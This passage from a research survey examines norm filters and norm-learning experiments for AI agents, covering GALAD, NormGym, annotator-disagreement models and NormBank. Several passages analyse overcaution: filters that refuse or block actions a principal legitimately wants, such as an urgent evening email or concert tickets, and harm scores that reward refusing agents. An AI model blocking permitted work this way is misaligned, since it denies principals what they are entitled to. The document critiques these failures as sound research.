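The paper's summary reports that GALAD reduced the frequency of harmful behavior by 25 percent and improved task performance by 4 percent. The 25 percent is the drop in harm per unit of completion compared with the original filter, from 0.44 to 0.33, while the harm score fell 15 percent, from 1.48 to 1.26. The 4 percent improvement is relative to a different agent, the filter with extra data. On average, no agent completed even 4 percent of a game.

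The results for individual games are more mixed than the averages. Compared with the original filter, GALAD had a lower harm score in 12 games, a higher one in 12 and the same score in one. The falls in *Suspended*, *Deadline* and *Zork I* together are about as large as the net fall across all 25 games. These results support the conclusion that Delphi helped in some games, but not that the method reliably reduces harm in a new one.

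Training a version of GALAD to favor actions that Delphi rated poorly didn't help it win, so bad behavior wasn't an easier way to get a high score. Adding a run-time filter based on a smaller model related to Delphi slightly increased harm, to 1.33, and reduced completion to 3.54 percent. A filter that used the games' own labels cut harm to 0.45, so much of GALAD's remaining harm came from failing to predict those labels.

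Those labels are uncertain. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed each of 210 labeled moments from the games, along with the 15 turns before it, to five crowd workers. The workers agreed with the label on whether the action was good or bad 67 percent of the time, on both that and who was affected 50 percent of the time, and on the complete label, including severity, only 24 percent of the time. The researchers then dropped severity from their scores.

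The workers also often disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same good-or-bad answer 83 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (about 76 percent here), was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls 0.30 "moderate", but it is low for labels used to judge whether an agent behaved well.

### A principal who is only a score

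None of these experiments includes a principal with their own values. The task score is the only stand-in for what a principal wants, so the results show how much task performance an agent loses by following common norms, but not whether any principal would want that trade-off.

The post office is the clearest example. A manager with a backlog of passport forms might be furious with a clerk who spent the day chatting with customers and finished 40 percent of the work. Another manager might think customers come first and the forms can wait. GG-shaped would behave the same way for both. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that a designer can make the agent more or less helpful by scaling the classifier's output, but that changes how much weight norms get in general, so a manager still couldn't ask for patience with elderly customers and brisk service for everyone else.

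The harm labels in the adventure games create a similar problem. The labelers judged each action without considering what had happened earlier in the story, so breaking into a house is always labeled harmful. *Zork I* awards points for getting into somebody's kitchen. An agent that enters the house raises both its task score and its harm score, so an agent that refuses looks better behaved. If a principal had a good reason for such an action, wrongly blocking it would count as an improvement.

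A simple change would have tested how well the agent serves a particular principal, as well as whether it complies with norms. Researchers could put two principals with different priorities into the same world, tell the agent about each, and measure how well it served them. In the post office, they would score the agent once by the first manager's wishes and once by the second's.

### Learning a group's own rules

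Many rules that matter to a principal come from a workplace, a club or a family, and a stranger could not guess them. Recent experiments therefore put an agent among others who already follow a rule and test whether it can discover it. The researchers invent arbitrary rules so that a language model can't have read about them in training. A norm model trained on crowd judgments would be useless here too, because the crowd wouldn't know the rules.

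In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a small language model as a newcomer in a group of agents that discusses difficult exam questions. The group has a hidden rule, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". If the newcomer's message breaks the rule, the other agents answer only "No response." If it complies, they share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. The newcomer starts by watching and gradually takes part more over 50 questions.

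An agent with only a memory of its last ten discussions almost never learned the rule, even when it ran on a frontier model. Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a second model that analyzes the group's conversations and edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. Results improved a lot, but they varied with the module, the model behind it and the rule. Agents followed the rule about 61 percent of the time when it needed only a small insertion, such as a symbol or an emoji, but about 17 percent of the time when it required using a word an exact number of times.

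The comparison with the memory-only agent is a little unfair. That agent was instructed to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if others wouldn't engage, with no mention of a hidden rule. The modules were instructed to look for a rule or to imitate the group's messages. The difference in results therefore partly reflects a hint, and a plain agent with the same hint might have done better.

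The more revealing experiment gave agents personal habits, such as using a star or writing the word "velmish" in their messages, but nobody was shunned for not sharing them. Modules that followed the real rule better also copied these habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. When the rule was to include a lightning bolt, one module treated a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish" as required in every message.

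One module predictably copied the group's habits, because it was instructed to make messages consistent with the way the group communicated. Other modules were instructed to infer what the group expected, or to compare messages the group accepted with those it rejected. They also copied habits, though paying attention to rejected messages seems to have reduced the copying somewhat.

Copying a harmless star emoji has no downside, so the researchers also tested habits that did. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents habits such as opening with a sonnet or reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. The strongest model's accuracy and its rate of following the rule both fell by more than half, whereas a sensible newcomer would have kept the emoji and dropped the sonnet. Wynn and colleagues contrast this result with experiments in which young children copied fewer pointless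 actions when copying had a downside.

The difference between descriptive norms (what people do) and injunctive norms (what people approve of) matters in practice. If the two longest-serving people in an office never send email after six, they may be following a rule or may just go home then. An agent that can't tell the difference will hold back an urgent evening message that its principal wants to send and that nobody in the office would mind. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related point about groups of language model agents playing games in which each decides how much to contribute to a common fund. Agents can behave similarly while holding different expectations, so researchers have to measure what the agents expect others to do and to approve of.

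*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the reactions easier to see. Its newcomer moves around a grid that represents a place such as a café, grocery store or post office, with six to ten agents in it. One of 50 hidden rules applies. It might forbid using a door or part of the floor, set the shape of a queue, or reserve some seats for people in shirts of a certain color. Any agent can break the rule, but doing so marks it for one step with a red X that everyone can see.

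The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule and writes down its best guess as it goes. It then has to apply its final guess in new situations, including some in places it hasn't seen. The researchers chose test situations in which the shortest path always breaks the rule. A run counts as a joint success only if the newcomer finishes its whole task without breaking the rule. This criterion is stricter than those in the older experiments, which reported task and norm scores separately, so an agent could score well on one by neglecting the other.

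Among seven language models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best joint success rate was 55.3 percent. The models could sometimes correct themselves after receiving a red X, but they learned little from red Xs given to other agents or from watching others comply. An agent in a real office might therefore have to offend people before it learned their norms. Fine-tuning on examples helped somewhat, but it did little to improve learning from others.

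NormGym still represents the principal only as a task score. The newcomer's reward is its task reward minus a penalty for each violation, and every violation counts as a mistake whatever the reason for it. A group's rule is in one way easier to learn than a particular principal's values, because the group marks every violation in public. A principal may say nothing when her agent does something she dislikes, or may not notice until much later. But her agent can ask her a question, whereas the newcomer in NormGym can only move or wait.

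## Annotation studies that predict disagreement instead of the majority label

An agent can ask its principal what she wants, but it has to know when asking is worth her time. Annotation researchers have built models that predict how much people will disagree about an example, or how a particular person will judge it. These predictions could help the agent decide when to ask. Most of this work concerns offensive posts, irony or emotions, but some uses judgments of everyday conduct.

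### Three ways to record the same votes

Suppose five annotators judge three short descriptions of behavior.

| | Farid | Grace | Hugo | Ines | Jonas | Majority label | Soft label (share accepting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I ask my sister to repay a £6 taxi fare | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject | Unacceptable | 0.4 |
| I bill a friend for her half of dinner | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject | Unacceptable | 0.4 |
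| I leave a party without saying goodbye | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject | Unacceptable | 0.4 |

Unlike the majority labels, the soft labels show how divided the annotators were, so a filter trained on them could ask the principal about these actions instead of blocking them. But all three soft labels are 0.4, so only the individual labels show that Farid and Grace accept both requests for money and dislike the silent exit. With those labels, an agent whose client resembled Farid could send the dinner bill and still remind the client to say goodbye.

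Individual labels leave out people's reasons, how strongly they feel and whether they would answer the same way next week. Individual labels are also harder to get than aggregated ones. Davani and colleagues point out that most datasets with several annotators per example include only the majority labels or the percentages.

Training a model on soft labels is simple, since a researcher can penalize the squared difference between the predicted share and the real one. For the dinner bill, where the real share is 0.4, the penalty would be 0.01 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.16 for a prediction of 0. Predicting individual annotators' labels takes more work because each annotator usually labels only a small part of the dataset.

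### A shared encoder with one output per annotator

Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. Its encoder, BERT, learns from everyone's labels and turns each post into a list of 768 numbers. A small output layer for each annotator learns only from that person's labels and turns the list into the probability that they would call the post hateful.

The training objective adds up the losses for all the labels that exist. With the usual loss for classification, it is

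L = Σᵢ Σ_{j ∈ A(i)} −log Pⱼ(yᵢⱼ | hᵢ).

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers for post *i*, A(i) is the set of annotators who labeled it, yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator *j* chose, and Pⱼ is the probability that *j*'s output layer assigns to that label. If Farid's layer assigns 90 percent to the label he chose, his term is 0.11, and if it assigns 20 percent, his term is 1.61. Annotators who did not label the post add no term.

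The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labeled the posts for hate speech, with about three labels per post. A standard model trained on majority labels predicted the majority with an F1 score of 57.3 out of 100. When the researchers instead took the majority vote of the 18 output layers, one per annotator, the score was 59.5, and training took about two minutes longer. Eighteen separate models took seven times as long to train and scored 53.5, because some annotators had labeled too few posts to train a model on.

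The shared model scored 63.2 on individual labels. The researchers did not measure how well the majority-label model would have predicted the same individuals' labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much an individual gains from having an output layer.

The spread of the 18 predictions might be more useful to a designer. Their variance averaged 0.049 when the model predicted the majority correctly and 0.170 when it didn't, roughly the variances of a 17–1 split and a 14–4 split. The spread also tracked the annotators' real disagreement better than a single model's confidence did. A norm filter could use it to decide which actions to refer to the principal, although the predictions were nearly unanimous in some of the cases the model got wrong.

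The method needs a lot of labels from each person. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, with 82 annotators, it beat the standard model for two emotions out of six. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each, it beat it for four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped. The method also can't make predictions for a new annotator, who has no output layer. The researchers suggest grouping similar annotators when there are thousands of them, which would give a new annotator a group to join.

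### Describing the annotator in words

Another way to handle new annotators is to give the model a description of the person along with the text. *When the Majority is Wrong* did this with comments that five people had each rated for offensiveness from 0 to 4. The model's input was a sentence or two about the annotator, such as her age, education and politics, followed by the comment. The input could also include her answers to a short survey, such as whether she had been a target of toxic comments.

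| What the model read about the annotator | Average error in predicting her rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| An ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

The paper's main aim was to predict how the people targeted by a comment would rate it. A second model reads the comment and lists the groups it might harm. The program then finds annotators whose descriptions match those groups and predicts their ratings. The error in predicting the targeted group's average rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who was rating. The second model was the weaker part. On 100 comments checked by hand, it listed exactly the right groups for 58 percent, and its list was at least partly right for 81 percent.

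Predicting how different groups of annotators would rate a text could help an agent whose work affects other people. Suppose a manager's agent drafts a job advertisement asking for "digital natives". Most annotators might see nothing wrong with the phrase, while older ones would notice that it discourages people their age from applying. A filter that predicted older people's ratings could flag the phrase when a filter that predicted the majority label would let it through. This would help protect applicants, but it wouldn't predict what the manager wants.

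### Choosing a simulated jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer choose whose opinions count. The designer allocates the seats on a jury, for example six to women over 60 and six to men under 30. The program fills the seats with annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would judge a new example, and repeats this with many draws. It averages each jury's verdicts and reports the median of those averages, so an unusual draw has little influence. The designer can also see how the simulated jurors split.

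The make-up of the jury can decide the outcome. If 70 percent of older people and 30 percent of younger people would reject an action, about 60 percent of a jury with nine older and three younger members will vote to reject it. With three older and nine younger members, about 40 percent will. The annotators of an ordinary dataset are also a jury, but its make-up depends on who took the job, not on a deliberate choice.

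*When the Majority is Wrong* objects that the person allocating seats may not know which group a statement targets, or may favor jurors who agree with her. The paper's model picks the group automatically, which removes her influence but introduces the mistakes described above.

A designer could also fill the whole jury with people who resemble a particular client. The verdict would then be the majority view of a smaller population, and it could still be wrong for her. A jury made up of only the client, with her verdict predicted from her own past answers, would be an annotator-level model.

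### Thirteen thousand people judging everyday conflicts

The studies so far are about text that people find offensive, but Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, predicted individual verdicts on behavior. They used the Reddit forum behind *Scruples*, where commenters judge whether the writer of a post was in the wrong. They kept only commenters with more than five verdicts, which left 210,000 verdicts from 13,000 people, or about 16 each. About 71 percent were "not wrong".

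The model received the title of a post and information about the commenter, drawn from her comments on other posts. The researchers removed the phrases that gave her verdict, then tried four ways of using the comments. The simplest turned each comment into a list of numbers and averaged the lists. Another put a random sample of comments before the title. The third trained a network to predict who had written each comment, and represented a person by how often the network predicted each author. The last linked people who had commented on the same posts, so that the model could use their connections. For comparison, a fifth version received only an ID.

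The next table shows the percentage of verdicts each version predicted correctly. In the first column, the people and posts in the test had also appeared in training, but the verdicts had not.

| Information about the commenter | Familiar people and posts | New people | New posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged comments | 86.1 | 86.0 | 66.5 |
| Authorship guesses | 85.5 | 85.2 | 68.4 |
| Links between commenters | 86.0 | 85.6 | 67.8 |
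| Pasted comments | 83.9 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| ID only | 85.1 | 84.3 | 66.7 |
| Always answering "not wrong" | 70 | 70 | 71 |

The best version predicted new people's verdicts about as well as those of people it had trained on, but the model had already learned from other people's verdicts on the same posts. The ID-only version got 84.3 percent right for new people, even though an ID that never appeared in training carries no information about the person. Reading a new person's comments therefore added only about 1.7 points.

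Plepi and colleagues did not test a model without personal information on this task, so the comparison with the ID is the closest measure of the gain. They did test one on an easier task, in which the model also read the comment that accompanied the verdict and had to work out the verdict. On new posts, the best personalized model did slightly better, getting 84.2 percent right compared with 83.0 percent for the model without personal information.

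An agent that has worked for someone for a while mostly faces the situation in the last column, a familiar client and a new action. All five versions were less accurate there than a program that always answers "not wrong". They did identify some of the "wrong" verdicts that such a program would miss, and their F1 scores, averaged over the two verdicts, were between 53 and 56, compared with about 41 for the program. But as a filter, they would have blocked many actions that the person thought were fine.

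The paper also concludes that personalization helps more when the conflict is between close relations, but family conflicts may just be easier to predict. With pasted comments, the F1 score was 61.6 for conflicts between strangers or coworkers and 67.9 for those within families. The ID-only version also scored higher on family conflicts, at 64.5 compared with 58.9. Adding the comments therefore raised F1 by 2.7 points for strangers or coworkers and 3.4 for families, only 0.7 points more.

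These models were tiny by current standards, and a large language model would interpret both the posts and the comments far better. The finding that test design matters so much is likely to last. If a company reports that its filter accurately predicts new clients' judgments, a buyer should ask whether the actions in the test were also new. Plepi and colleagues never tested new people on new posts, the situation an agent faces when it starts work, because separating both would have meant discarding some of the data.

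### The 2025 shared task

Learning With Disagreements is a competition in which research teams predict how annotators differ. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the share of annotators choosing each label, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another, but not moral judgment.

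This table gives the average error in predicting individuals' annotations. For sarcasm and paraphrase, which people rated on a scale, the error is the distance between the predicted and actual ratings as a percentage of the scale.

| Dataset | Annotators | Best system | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
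| Whether a sentence follows | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

Systems did best on the two small datasets, where the same four people had labeled every example and written an explanation for each label. The top systems used those explanations. An agent would rarely have such a record. On the irony dataset, where annotators had labeled about 190 examples each, only one team did significantly better than a program that always gave the most common answer.

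That team's system, Opt-ICL, a large language model first trained on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement, came first overall in both tasks. To predict a person's next label, it used as many of their earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. Removing those examples made its predictions much worse, but removing the person's demographic details made almost no difference.

The three best teams also estimated the overall split by counting the labels they predicted for each individual. On irony, the winner's predicted shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a program that always predicted the most common split. The rankings in the two tasks were similar, which suggests that modeling individuals is at least a reasonable way to model a group.

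Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues call this a limitation, since a real system has to handle people who were not in its training data.

### Reasoning and repeated sampling

A designer without any individual labels could ask a language model how people's labels would split. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of asking, using models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and five datasets about hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers.

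The first experiment compared two ways of estimating the percentage of annotators who would say yes: asking the model for it directly, or asking ten times for the most likely answer and counting the replies. Asking directly gave the more accurate split in 98 percent of comparisons on examples that divided annotators, but repeated sampling was usually better at finding the majority label.

This makes sense, because the two methods measure different things. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60 percent of people would object to something. If someone asks it ten times for the most likely verdict, it should answer "object" every time, so 100 percent of its answers will be objections. A filter that used repeated sampling to find contested actions would therefore miss many of them.

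The researchers also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On divided examples with no sample answers in the prompt, ordinary models were off by an average of 26 percentage points when they answered at once and 21 when they first reasoned step by step. Reasoning models were off by 25. With five sample answers in the prompt, ordinary models were off by 24 points either way, and reasoning models by 26. Reasoning before answering can therefore help, but training on problems with one right answer seems to reduce the benefit. In a sample that the researchers read, the reasoning models' answers were mostly based on the assumption that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines the same way.

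All of these errors are large. An example counted as divided if the minority had between a third and a half of the votes, so a program that always predicted 50 percent for the divided examples would never have been off by more than 17 points. Those examples would have to be identified in advance, but the same is true for a filter meant to refer them to a client.

Ni and colleagues trained small models on thousands of real labels, and these models often predicted how people's labels would split better than the best large model did. On ordinary hate speech examples, the small models' predictions of disagreement correlated at 0.55 with the real disagreement, versus 0.46 for the best large model. The large models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may have closed this gap, but collecting several real opinions on each example was worth the effort at the time.

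Another way to use extra computing is to generate many answers and choose the one that scores best, which works well in mathematics. Leonardelli and colleagues report that one team tried this in the shared task and it didn't help, but averaging the answers or taking a vote among them did.

### The pluralistic moral gap

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, asked whether language models can match the spread of moral opinion as well as the majority. They collected posts from the same Reddit forum, all from the second half of 2024. A language model rewrote each post to remove the forum's style, and the researchers kept only the 7 percent that the model never recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, about 32 for each.

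They asked each model for a verdict as many times as there were human judgments, and measured the gap as

Δᵢ = |share of people who found action *i* acceptable − share of the model's answers that did|.

The GPT models had an average gap of about 0.25. A panel of ten models from several companies, which took turns answering, had the smallest gap, at 0.22. When at least 90 percent of people agreed, the models matched them well. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel, because the models usually settled on one verdict, most often "acceptable".

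The dataset has about equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of agreement, from 50–60 percent up to 90–100 percent. A model that gave the majority's verdict every time it was asked about a dilemma would be off by the size of the minority, which is the min(q, 1 − q) limit from earlier and averages about 0.25 here. The GPT models' average gap is about the same, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they misjudge what most people think.

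How the models were asked probably also explains part of the gap. Russo and colleagues asked for verdicts and counted them, which is similar to the method that did poorly for Ni and colleagues. Models asked directly for an estimate may do better, as GPT-4.5 did when Strimling and colleagues asked it for average ratings of everyday behavior. The gap still matters for someone who asks for advice once, because they get one verdict and no hint that others would disagree.

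The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The researchers sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common made up 82 percent of the models' mentions and 35 percent of the people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22 percent of the models' mentions and less than 6 percent of the people's.

The proposed remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives a model a different set of values each time it answers. The researchers first counted how often people mentioned each value across the whole dataset, a list called G₀. They then estimated a list Gₜ for each topic *t*:

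Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀), with α = 10.

This formula keeps each topic's list fairly close to the overall one but lets it vary, so loyalty could count for more in family disputes, for example. A smaller α would allow more variation. For each answer, the program draws a few values and weights from the topic's list, such as loyalty 0.5, honesty 0.3 and fairness 0.2, and instructs the model to judge by them.

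The average gap fell from 22 percentage points with the panel to 8 with the profiles, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. The specific values in the profiles seem to matter, because the gap didn't fall just from adding random instructions that could spread the answers out. The researchers also drew profiles from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral judgment, and those didn't help.

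The 8 points may still be optimistic, because the profiles came from explanations people had written about the same dilemmas. A company would need to show that profiles from one set of dilemmas work on another. The method also matches a group without identifying anyone in it, so it still wouldn't show which side an agent's client was on. Replacing the random profile with the client's own values would be more useful to an agent, but Russo and colleagues did not test this.

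### How much of the disagreement is error

Some annotators misread the question or click the wrong button. A skeptic could say that a model trained on disagreement partly learns to predict these mistakes, which majority voting is meant to remove.

With small panels, accidental errors can look like real disagreement. Suppose everyone accepts an action, but each of five annotators gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time by accident. At least one will dissent on 41 percent of such actions, and a soft label will show a split that doesn't exist. At least two will dissent on only 8 percent, which is why Ni and colleagues required at least two dissenters for their divided examples.

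The small models predicted fairly well where people would disagree about hate speech, which would be impossible if the disagreement were random error. They failed to predict disagreement about the helpfulness of chatbot answers, where the correlation was 0.02 or less. The best large model reached 0.23 on the same examples, so some of that disagreement wasn't random either.

Annotators can also check each other's work. For one of the datasets in the shared task, four annotators explained their labels and later judged whether each label and explanation was valid. This helps separate mistakes from real differences of interpretation. A designer could do the same for a norm dataset. It takes much more time than counting votes, but only the contested actions would need it.

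### What demographics can predict

Several of these studies found that age and gender do little to predict a person's judgments. When Russo and colleagues told a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender, it matched people slightly less well than the best GPT models did without that instruction. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the jury-learning experiments, too, demographics improved predictions little once the model had the annotator's identity.

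*When the Majority is Wrong* has the best evidence that demographics do help. Adding them reduced its model's error from 0.88 to 0.79. But giving the model only the annotator's gender, or only her education, raised the error to 1.0. A useless detail should leave the error about the same, so the increase suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. The gain from demographics may therefore be smaller than it looks.

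Even a large difference between groups can be a poor predictor of individuals' views. In the earlier example of freelancers and employees, knowing the client's job halved the filter's error rate, but the two groups' approval rates were 60 points apart. If 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men approved of an action, knowing the client's gender would cut the error rate only from 50 percent to 40.

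Defenders of demographic data can reply that even if religion predicts most ratings poorly, someone who wants to know whether a statement demeans a religious group has to know which annotators belong to that group. *When the Majority is Wrong* adds that members of a group disagree among themselves, and its model predicts both the average and the spread of their ratings.

Asking a client a few questions about her opinions may predict her judgments as well as collecting her full demographic details, and it is less intrusive. The paper got the same error of 0.79 with only three facts about each annotator: their race, which social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. An agent could ask its client a few opinion questions during setup. Inferring her views from old comments, as Plepi and colleagues did, would need her permission. They warn that the same methods could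 be used to profile people, and recommend telling users and letting them opt out.

### From annotators to principals

Nearly all of these models predict how somebody judges what other people do or write, which is different from what she would want an agent to do for her. Grace thinks it is acceptable for a stranger to bill a friend for dinner, but she might be mortified if her own agent did it. Hugo disapproves of such bills, but he might want to send one to a friend who has not paid for anything in two years. Even a perfect model of their labels would produce a false pass for Grace and a false block for Hugo.

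Even a small difference between how people judge strangers and what they want for themselves would undo much of the benefit of predicting individuals. Suppose a model predicts a client's judgments of strangers with 85 percent accuracy, and she wants something different for herself 20 percent of the time. By the earlier formula for total error, the model's predictions would match what she wants for herself about 71 percent of the time.

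None of these studies measured how often people want something different for themselves from what they accept when a stranger does it. Researchers could measure this by showing people the same actions twice, once as something a stranger did and once as something an agent proposes to do for them, and counting how often their answers change. They would also need to include decisions that raise no moral question, such as the five-year deposit, because those never appear on a forum where people argue about who was in the wrong.

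One of these systems, Venire, predicts the judgments of the same people who make the decisions. Koshy and colleagues built it for the volunteers who moderate Reddit communities. Usually only one moderator rules on each case, but in two earlier audits, moderators disagreed with each other on 13 and 23 percent of comments. Venire predicts how each moderator on a team would rule and recommends a vote by several of them when it predicts a disagreement.

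In a simulation with a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of the cases to a panel made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set, in which crowd workers applied a real rule from one community, similar consistency required sending 60 percent. An agent that referred 60 percent of its actions to its client would save her little work, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the model predicts the judgments of the people involved.

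Moderators judge other people's posts under rules their community has agreed on. Collaborative filtering of app permissions, which predicts one person's choices from those of similar people, is closer to what an agent needs. Both methods depend on a record of past decisions, which a new client doesn't have, so her agent would still have to start from majority opinion.

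## Datasets and experiments on norms that depend on role and situation

A new client has no record of past decisions, but her agent usually has some information about her role and situation. Its information may include that she is a nurse on a hospital ward and that a message is for a patient. Whether an action is acceptable often depends on such facts. It is rude for a stranger to ask a man how much he drinks, but a nurse admitting him to hospital asks as part of her job. A filter given only the sentence "I ask a man how much he drinks" cannot distinguish these cases.

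A role-conditioned norm model scores an action using the actor's role, the setting and other facts. It computes f(a, r, s), where *a* is the action, *r* is the role and *s* is the other information about the situation, whereas an ordinary norm model computes only f(a). The same description of an action can therefore get different scores when the role or situation changes.

### Why the same act gets different verdicts

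Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, argue that people mostly choose how to behave by answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" People usually answer it by habit, much as a language model continues a text, without comparing the expected results of their options.

This explains why judgments of the same behavior change with role and setting. Loud talk is fine outdoors and rude in a cinema, and a judge may do things in court that a litigant may not. In the theory, a behavior is normative when people conventionally encourage it or discourage the alternative, even among strangers. Their reactions range from smiles and gossip to imprisonment. Many norms are also arbitrary, such as wearing black at funerals, so a model can't infer them from the act alone and has to learn them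 for each setting.

Leibo and colleagues also claim that their theory is simpler than theories in which people maximize a reward. A role-conditioned norm model depends only on the much less ambitious claim that judgments vary with role and setting, which few people would dispute.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on a table. She will probably eat the apple, unless she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him. Leibo and colleagues assume that adults with the same language and culture respond to familiar situations in much the same way, and that their memories account for most of the differences between them. A role-conditioned model can learn these shared responses, but it would still lack Alice's memory of Bob's request.

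### NormBank

The main dataset of this kind is *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023). It contains 155,000 norms, each with the conditions under which it holds. The researchers organized these conditions using the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of social life as a kind of theater, in which people play roles on a set.

| Part of the scene | Examples | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Restaurant, bus, elevator | 129 |
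| Environment | Time of day, noise, country | 404 conditions |
| Role | Waiter, customer | 928 |
| Attributes of the person | Age bracket, religion, diet | 578 conditions |
| Behavior | Drinking alcohol, going on a date | About 113 per setting |

GPT-3, an early large language model, listed the roles and behaviors for each setting. Annotators in the United States then received a behavior and a setting, and described when the behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. Most earlier projects had instead given annotators a situation and asked them to judge the behavior in it. Annotators could join conditions with "and" or "or". For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or is a patient and is checking in. Annotators earned a bonus for each condition they added, and used 2.6 conditions per norm on average.

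A single extra condition can reverse a verdict, as in this example about drinking soda:

| What the model knows about the person | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Actively working | Okay |
| A waiter | Okay |
| A waiter who is actively working | Not okay |

Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because a new fact can cancel a conclusion that was reasonable without it. Each fact alone suggests "okay", and only the combination gives the right answer, so a designer can't score the role and the situation separately and then combine the scores.

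There are far too many combinations to label. Pairing each of the 928 roles with about 113 behaviors gives roughly 100,000 pairs, and adding one environmental condition to each pair gives about 40 million combinations. A model has to generalize from the small fraction that people have labeled. The paper's best classifier, a small model called RoBERTa, chose the right label out of three 75.4 percent of the time for pairs of settings and behaviors not seen in training.

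That figure measures agreement with the annotator who wrote the entry, not what most people would accept. When other people checked a sample of the human-written entries, a majority judged only 55 percent of the situations correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. One annotator wrote that honoring ancestors is normal for Cambodians on Cambodian New Year, but another, who didn't know the tradition, called it unexpected. A designer would need several judgments of each entry to learn what most people think.

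The labels also combine what people do with what they approve of. "Unexpected" covers both forbidden behavior and behavior that is merely very unlikely. The performance artist's order of fish heads could still be unexpected when the filter's input includes her profession, because few performance artists order them.

Context can prevent some obvious errors in which a model rejects acceptable behavior. Ziems and colleagues found that Delphi disapproved of yelling and of asking someone about their sex life. NormBank includes situations where each is acceptable, such as yelling on a roller coaster and asking about someone's sex life while carrying out a routine medical checkup.

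Context can also create new false blocks. About a quarter of the norms mention an attribute such as age, gender or religion. If a 75-year-old client wants tickets to an all-night rave, a model given her age might block a purchase it would otherwise have approved, because most people her age wouldn't want the tickets.

Ziems and colleagues say that NormBank describes norms and that nobody should use it for advice or personal guidance. People who download it must sign an agreement saying they understand this. A filter that blocked actions because NormBank lists them as unexpected would be hard to reconcile with that agreement.

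### Whether people hold an AI agent to the same norms

NormBank's annotators described how people behave. A designer who uses their labels for an agent assumes that a program may do for a person whatever that person's role allows her to do. Lazar disputed this assumption on philosophical grounds. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) tested it in two economic games.

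In the first game, one participant decides how to divide £10 with a stranger, who must accept the result. The researchers recruited a representative sample in the United Kingdom and kept 1,153 people after an attention check. About half read that the participant made the decision, and the others read that the participant had delegated it to a large language model. Everyone rated all 11 whole-pound splits on a four-point scale, which the researchers coded from −1 (very socially inappropriate) to 1 (very socially appropriate).

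Participants could earn a 50p bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen split matched the most common answer in their group. This gave them a reason to report what they thought the norm was, even if they preferred something else. In the earlier surveys of everyday manners, it was unclear whether respondents were reporting the norm or their own preferences.

Participants in both groups rated an equal split the most appropriate. However, they rated eight of the 11 splits, those giving the stranger £0 to £7, less appropriate when they came from a language model. This included the equal split. The largest difference was 0.21, when the stranger got £4. Neighboring answers on the scale are 0.67 apart, so this is equivalent to about three in ten participants choosing one step lower. For the three most generous splits, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

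A difference of this size would change a filter's output only on borderline actions. For example, if people would rate an action 0.1 when a person does it and −0.1 when an agent does it, a filter trained on human conduct would let the agent do it even though people find that slightly inappropriate. A role-conditioned model should therefore have two role inputs, one for the principal and one for whoever carries out the action.

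In the second game, the stranger can reject the offer, which leaves both sides with nothing. The study asked 1,505 participants in the United States to rate how appropriate it would be to reject each offer. Their ratings did not differ significantly depending on whether a person or a language model did the rejecting. Participants thought it more appropriate to reject a generous offer from a language model than one from a person, but no more appropriate to reject a low one.

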